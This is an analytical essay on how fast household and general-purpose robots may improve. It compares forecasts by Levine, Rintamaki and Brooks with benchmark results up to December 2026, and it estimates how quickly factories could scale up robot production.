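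Levine's nearer forecast has come true in a narrow sense. He defined success as a robot doing something people want done, competently enough to do it for real. Within five months, Physical Intelligence was describing how Weave's robot folded customers' clothes at the laundromat. But the definition is easy to meet, and Ambi Robotics' package sorters had already met it. Recordings from the laundromat improved the next model, as he expected, though that model still did the same job.

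Running a house is a far larger task. Levine describes an owner who tells the robot once that dinner is at six and laundry is on Saturdays, then leaves it to work for six months or a year. At 20 chores a day, the robot would do about 3,600 in six months. With a 99% success rate, it would fail at one every five days, which many owners might tolerate if the failure were a badly folded towel. Helix 2.5 fails at 44% of the chores it was trained for.

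To get from one to the other by 2030, robots would have to improve faster than the power laws predict. Levine believes they can. He said in April 2026 that once a model starts remixing what it has learned, its capabilities rise "more than linearly" with the amount of data, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*.

The number of commands a robot can attempt could grow faster than the number of recordings it learns from. Suppose it has learned 20 actions and 50 objects and can combine them freely, which gives 1,000 commands. Recordings of ten more objects add 200 commands, and recordings of another ten objects and five new actions add 550. But this count doesn't measure how often each command succeeds, and the scaling studies find diminishing returns in success rates, so a robot might soon attempt ten thousand chores and fail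 at a third of them.

The published evidence can't confirm even the claim about numbers. The π0.7 team's experiment on varied data kept the amount of data fixed, so it shows that variety matters but not how abilities grow with more data. Asked when a system based on π0.7 might ship, Levine declined to speculate, according to Live in the Future.

### "One nine" by the end of 2026

Rintamaki's forecast is bolder and much easier to check. He wrote that by the end of 2026, robotic manipulation "could be" as fast as a person's, with general-purpose reliability of at least 90%.

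His main reason was that developers could improve robots in many ways at once. They could add data from simulation, internet video, first-person recordings, teleoperation and working robots, and give models more computing time to choose each action. The robot maker 1X had recently reported new household skills using only 900 hours of first-person video and 70 hours of teleoperation. Rintamaki thought some of these inputs could grow more than 100-fold within the year.

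He was right about the data. A hundred times 1X's video is 90,000 hours, and by November 2026 at least two companies each had a million hours of data.

As of December 2026, no public result shows a robot completing 90% of varied tasks in the real world, at any speed. RoboColosseum's systems fell far short, and Helix 2.5 finished little more than half of its trained chores, within generous time limits. DYNA-2 came nearest, with 87% of its work acceptable at a new site, but it was doing only one job. GEN-1 was both fast and 99% reliable, but only on single tasks.

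Rintamaki's claim has almost certainly failed as a prediction. A robot with one nine of general reliability would have been easy to recognize, and the best outside test found failure rates nearly nine times too high. Rintamaki did call the claim provocative, said that tests able to measure it were primitive, and wrote "could" rather than "will". A laboratory may also have a better robot that it hasn't shown.

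The input grew as he expected, so the failure is evidence against any forecast that infers general reliability directly from hours of data.

### Frontier models as a shortcut

In August 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a policy organization, published *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress*, which offered a different reason to expect sudden gains. "Frontier models" here means the most capable general-purpose language and image models.

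A better frontier model doesn't normally produce a better robot, because the small, older vision-language models that robot teams can use are already good enough to identify a cup or parse a command. The full essay, by Michael, describes two ways this could change. A frontier model might become quick and capable enough to control a robot, most likely by making the decisions and leaving split-second movement to a specialized policy. Or it might help researchers build better robot models, by writing simulations that model friction accurately, recovering the missing movements from existing video, or inventing a new training method.

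Either route could bypass the slow collection of robot data. Michael notes that robotics has no standard scaling laws yet and warns that extrapolating from any that emerge could badly underestimate progress.

The first route soon gained some support. GPT-6 Astra appeared the following month, general-purpose models did at least as well as specialized ones on RoboColosseum's open-ended tasks, and Astra's successor improved quickly in simulation. In HomeBody, Astra chose ready-made skills for a humanoid, which was the division of labour Michael expected.

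In the same tests, the general-purpose models could plan but were poor at grasping, and they rarely finished a task on real robots. That fits Michael's main caveat that robots may need data that only slow, tedious collection can provide. Michael also notes that coding agents, though very useful elsewhere, had not yet dramatically accelerated robotics, and takes this as possible evidence against the shortcut.

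The essay gives no date or probability, so events can't prove it wrong. It is useful to a forecaster as a reason to widen the range towards earlier dates. If real robots finished many more tasks with a new frontier model, while the robots, their skills and their data stayed the same, that would be a clear sign that the shortcut was working.

### Brooks on touch

Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that most humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data, because skilled handling depends on touch, which video doesn't record. A human hand has about 17,000 pressure-sensitive receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetized, she fumbled, dropped matches and took about four times as long,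 although she could see normally.

Brooks disagrees with supporters of learning from video about why computers mastered speech, images and text. They often say it happened once researchers stopped hand-coding rules and supplied enough data, while he argues that people had first found the right form for the data. Engineers spent decades working out which parts of a sound signal a telephone had to carry for speech to be intelligible, and speech recognition learned from signals processed in much the same way. Nobody has an equivalent for touch, which people cannot yet record, send and replay. Brooks also doubts that a policy should map each camera image straight to a movement, since people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

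He concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He predicts that the dexterity of working robots may improve markedly by 2036 but will still be "pathetic" compared with that of a human hand.

Robots have since done tasks that seemed to need touch. Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key without force sensors in the Robot Olympics, whose designer, Benjie Holson, works with Brooks. Figure's plan to learn from first-person video was one of the main things Brooks criticized. Within a year it led to Helix 2.5, which made large gains from pretraining, so video is evidently of some use.

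But Brooks had already conceded much of this. His essay quotes Holson's explanation that folding towels and T-shirts needs little force, no finger sensing and a precision of only one to three centimetres. Figure chose towels, toys and bedding. The robot that turned the key took about five times as long as a person, a slowdown close to that in the match experiment. The results so far suggest that cameras can replace touch for many household jobs if the robot works more slowly. They don't show whether that also holds for buttons, cables and small screws.

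Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a humanoid. Brooks expects successful humanoids to have wheels and, in many cases, two-fingered grippers, and he expects people to keep calling them humanoids. Reflex, a robot that answers the door at its maker's office, already has wheels and pincers. A robot like Reflex could fulfill Levine's forecast and still be consistent with Brooks's.

### Four speeds of change, and Brooks's record

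Brooks argues that people make bad forecasts by confusing four speeds. A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype can spread within months. Deployment at scale usually takes 20 years or more, even for software. Linux, for example, appeared in 1991, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Reshaping an economy has taken more than 50 years of continuous deployment. So new robot models can appear every few months while ordinary homes change very slowly.

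When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks answered that people had made the same mistake about every earlier technology. The warning is fair, but examples of slow adoption can't show that fast adoption is impossible. His own scorecard includes an exception, the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which he did not foresee. The rocket launched 46 times in its first eight years and 582 times in its first sixteen. He puts the sustained growth at 38% a year, which is very high for complex hardware.

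Few forecasters have kept a public record as long as Rodney Brooks has. In January 2018 he published dated predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, and he has scored them every year since. He reviewed them again in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Prediction from 2018 | Date | Position in mid-2026, according to Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Safe, as Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and aimed for ten in 2026 |
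| A robot that helps elderly people wash, get out of bed and so on | Not before 2028 | Safe, with no solid demonstration of even one such task |
| A robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | Not before 2028 | Safe, with no plausible demonstration |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | Not yet achieved |
| Sub-orbital tourist flights more than once a week | By 2026 | Wrong, because both companies had paused flights |

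Brooks has a good record of predicting what would not happen. In 2018 many people expected driverless taxis everywhere within a few years, and he was right to doubt it. He thinks he was slightly too optimistic overall.

The record is less informative about when things will happen. Most of the predictions are that something will not happen before a given date, so they count as correct even if it never happens. Brooks also scores his own predictions, and he settled two of the robot ones 18 months early. However, he made the taxi prediction easier to prove wrong by agreeing to count services that rely on remote staff.

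His verdict on homes may already need revising. He complained that companies filmed their robots on movie sets with wide, clear walkways. Weeks later, Figure tested Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes with their existing furniture. The chores did not include climbing stairs or moving generally around a cluttered house, so the demonstration he had in mind has still not happened. If it happened tomorrow, it would still fit the date he forecast in 2018.

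Brooks and Levine both have commercial reasons for their views. Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots to customers who might otherwise wait for humanoids, and Levine's company needs investors who expect general-purpose models to work.

### Robots at work in December 2026

The obstacles to daily use are partly mechanical. A robot that does a task once is much easier to build than one that does it hundreds of times a day for years, especially in a dusty factory or a greasy kitchen, as the Hindustan Times explains. For example, wires break after repeated bending, a kind of failure that no scaling law covers. Reflex's maker therefore wants its wiring to survive at least 20 million bends. A joint that bent once a second for 16 hours a day would reach that number in just under a year.

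Sales also give a poor picture of usefulness. Entertainment, research and data collection accounted for over three fifths of the robots shipped between January and June 2026, according to the research firm Counterpoint. Robots can easily practise sports and dance routines in simulation, but they perform them almost blind and may trip over an unexpected kerb. The best mechanical hands may now be as dexterous as human hands, but Ludovic Righetti of New York University and Brooks both say they lack the sensitivity of human hands.

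Optimists answer that robots don't have to be finished to be worth using. A person can take over by remote control when the software fails, and each takeover becomes training data. Some companies already employ workers in low-wage countries to watch over small fleets of delivery robots. Prices are also falling. The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025.

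Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, goes further. He expects that once robots can reliably perform a series of dexterous actions, existing AI will be able to chain them into complex work, and that a robot will be able to assemble others like itself in less than two years. That timeline looks too short, because in February 2026 Rivière and Denain placed assembling IKEA furniture in their lowest grade, early research, and a robot has many more parts than a bookcase.

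### How many robots factories could build

Even a perfect robot model would change little until there were enough robots to run it. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates robot production in 2025 and its recent growth.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
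| Robot arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |

Extending the trend in humanoid output to 2031 gives about 75 million robots a year. Denain and Rivière distrust that figure because output started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Generalist's data total is a similarly weak basis for a forecast, because it also reflects a short period of growth from a low base.

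They therefore also estimated production from the supply of components. A humanoid in their model needs six planetary reducers, gearboxes that trade a motor's speed for force, and the world makes about 3 million a year. If all of them went into humanoids, factories could build 500,000 robots a year. The supply of cameras, batteries and bearings would not limit production at that scale. Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China if funding is unlimited, and usually two years or more elsewhere.

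Denain and Rivière judge that if robots became so useful that demand exploded at the end of 2027, humanoid production could clearly reach 1.5–3 million a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5–10 million plausible, and more than 15 million likely only if things went unusually well. Brooks criticizes a chief executive who promised humanoids in 10% of US households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots in the US alone, so too few would probably be built to keep the promise, even if they could do everything he claimed.

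A forecast about humanoids is a poor guide to robots in general. Arms on wheeled bases might spread sooner than humanoids, since they need no legs and fewer scarce parts, and four-legged robots already outnumber humanoids five to one.

Production could accelerate if robots built robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a tentative note from the research group Forethought, uses two methods to estimate how quickly the number of robots might then double, and both give about a year. The first method starts from US manufacturing, which each year produces value equal to about half of its physical capital. At that rate the capital could reproduce itself in roughly two years, and Forethought expects AI management to shorten that.

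The second is based on a hypothetical $100,000 humanoid that works day and night and does $240,000 worth of labour a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly costs much more, which lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years. Replacing expensive human planning with AI brings it back to about one year.

Both estimates start from AI that can already control a robot as well as people control their own bodies, so they describe what might happen after general-purpose robots arrive and don't help predict when that will be. Forethought expects physical work to change later and more slowly than office work, because data about physical work costs more and because a company can copy software in minutes but needs years to build millions of machines. The number of robots in the world took six years to double most recently.

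### What the trends can support

The measurements are good enough for some forecasts, as long as they stay close to the tasks and periods that produced them.

| Task | Within a year | Two to five years | Beyond five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repeated job at a known site | Failures roughly halved with practice, and faster work | A rough date for a target, if the site has its own record of interventions | Depends more on cost and durability than on learning |
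| Trained chores in new homes | Higher success, by an unknown amount | Reliable robots for a few forgiving chores are plausible | Scenarios only |
| Any command in any home | Higher scores on existing tests | Scenarios only, including a jump from frontier models | No basis for a date |

The forecast in the first row has the most support because practice and deployment have repeatedly improved performance on the same job. Forecasts for trained chores depend on a few company tests, the strongest of which is Figure's. The only large outside test of open-ended commands lasted six weeks, which is enough to set a starting level but not to show a trend. Forecasts of robot numbers are most reliable over about a year, because robots shipped in that time must come from factories that are already built or under construction.

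Much of the argument between optimists and sceptics would be easier to settle if both sides made forecasts that could be proved wrong. "Robots will do housework by 2030" is already true if folding towels counts as housework. A more testable forecast would be that by the end of 2030 a robot will complete 90% of 50 chores chosen by outsiders, in 30 homes where it has never trained, in no more than twice the time a person needs and with no remote help. Levine's median implies roughly even odds on something like that, and Brooks would presumably bet heavily against it.
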